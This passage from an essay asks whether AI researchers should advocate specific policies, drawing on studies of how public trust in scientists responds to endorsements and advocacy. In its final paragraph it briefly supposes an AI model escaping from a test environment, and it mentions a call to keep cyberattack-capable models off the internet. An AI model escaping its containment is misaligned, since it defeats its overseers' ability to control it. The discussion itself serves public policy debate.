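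By analogy, AI researchers could probably support popular measures, such as independent safety tests, without losing much trust, but they might lose more by calling for a halt to AI development. However, the participants read only one post, and nobody argued with Wilson or accused him of having a financial interest. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the results but warned scientists not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything without considering the consequences, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

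Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, found a much larger loss of trust when a scientific journal took sides in an election. In the summer of 2021, he recruited 4,260 Americans and told a random half that *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The others read about the journal's new visual design. This table shows how the endorsement changed trust, in standard deviations.

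| Belief | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

All four losses among Trump supporters were statistically significant, but only the first gain among Biden supporters was. Zhang also offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants. About 23% of Trump supporters who had heard about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 37% of those who had not. The endorsement had little or no effect on what people thought of either candidate.

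Zhang's results apply less directly to AI letters because the letters ask for policies and don't tell people how to vote. He draws on Donner's scale of advocacy, in which the risk to a scientist's credibility grows as value judgments play a larger role. Supporting a policy is lower on this scale than recommending a political tactic for achieving it, such as voting for a candidate or joining a protest. Bengio's appeal to researchers to quit their jobs was probably riskier by this measure than signing the extinction statement.

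A letter calling for international control of AI could still look partisan. President Trump has rejected such control, so some of his supporters may see the letter as an attack on him. Signers such as Steve Bannon make that less likely.

Zhang also found that the endorsement did two to three times as much damage to *Nature* among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who had fully expected one. This suggests that taking sides does the most harm to bodies known for neutrality. The finding is a better argument for keeping recommendations out of the International AI Safety Report than for telling Bengio not to sign letters, since people already know him as an advocate.

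*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, from a survey of 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies. About a quarter were neutral on questions like this, so roughly half must have agreed.

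This is encouraging for scientists who want to make demands, but the survey questions were not about AI researchers. Participants read a definition of scientists as people who study "nature, medicine, physics, economics, history, and psychology, among other things", so probably few of them were thinking of engineers who own shares in OpenAI. People may also support advocacy in general but object when a scientist advocates something they dislike, as Kotcher's participants did with nuclear power.

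How scientists present a demand matters too. *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat* (Post and Bienzeisler, 2024) compared two ways a scientist could give policy advice. The scientist either claimed that science proved a policy right, or offered the policy as an option and admitted that one discipline could address only part of the problem. The second approach reduced political polarization in trust, mainly by raising trust among people whose politics conflicted most with the advice.

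### Do AI scientists have special authority on policy?

Knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify someone to design a regulator or predict what China will do. Geoffrey Hinton's objection to the pause letter, that people in China would not stop, was a political judgment. Pielke thinks experts should learn about politics before they take part in it. Scientists can also work with people who already understand it.

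This objection isn't a reason to prefer short statements to detailed ones. Scientists' authority depends on how close a demand is to their own work, and a very specific demand can be closer than a general one. The 2023 signers compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which requires knowledge of all three. The October 2026 signers asked companies to keep models capable of cyberattacks off the internet, and many computer scientists know a lot about containing dangerous software.

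Many signers also have financial interests, including some who don't work at AI companies. Bengio has something at stake too, since Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work in October 2026. *There is not one public* cites research suggesting that people are more willing to let scientists influence policy when they think the scientists are motivated by the public interest. It also cites a 2016 survey in which only 23% of American adults thought that concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time. AI scientists who own shares in AI companies may have even more trouble convincing people. Organizers could help readers judge by listing each signer's financial interests.

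But self-interest can also keep scientists quiet. Bengio wrote that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He called this "motivated reasoning" and now wonders whether the world would be better off if he had listened earlier. A rule that scientists with a stake in AI should not make demands would silence critics inside the companies but not the companies' lobbyists.

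Governments face what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". They may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data. A scientist who refuses to recommend anything until the evidence is conclusive accepts the second risk.

However, speaking up may not achieve much. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) tested how 2,856 Americans responded to stories about an environmental scientist who endorsed or joined a climate protest. The scientist's involvement did not reduce support for oil and gas drilling. A letter to officials might work better, since it doesn't have to change public opinion, but the experiment didn't test this.

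Few people outside the companies understand the most advanced systems. At the UN briefing, Ressa said that only developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, and that "everyone else gets what they choose to share". This is a strong reason for scientists to tell officials what they know, but a weaker reason for them to demand a policy, because an informed official can weigh the facts against other concerns. The case for demanding a policy is stronger when the official can't work out what the facts imply. A minister who learns that a model has escaped from a test environment still won't know whether a better environment would have contained it. A computer scientist can tell her that, and can add openly, as a citizen, that she should make companies build the better environment.
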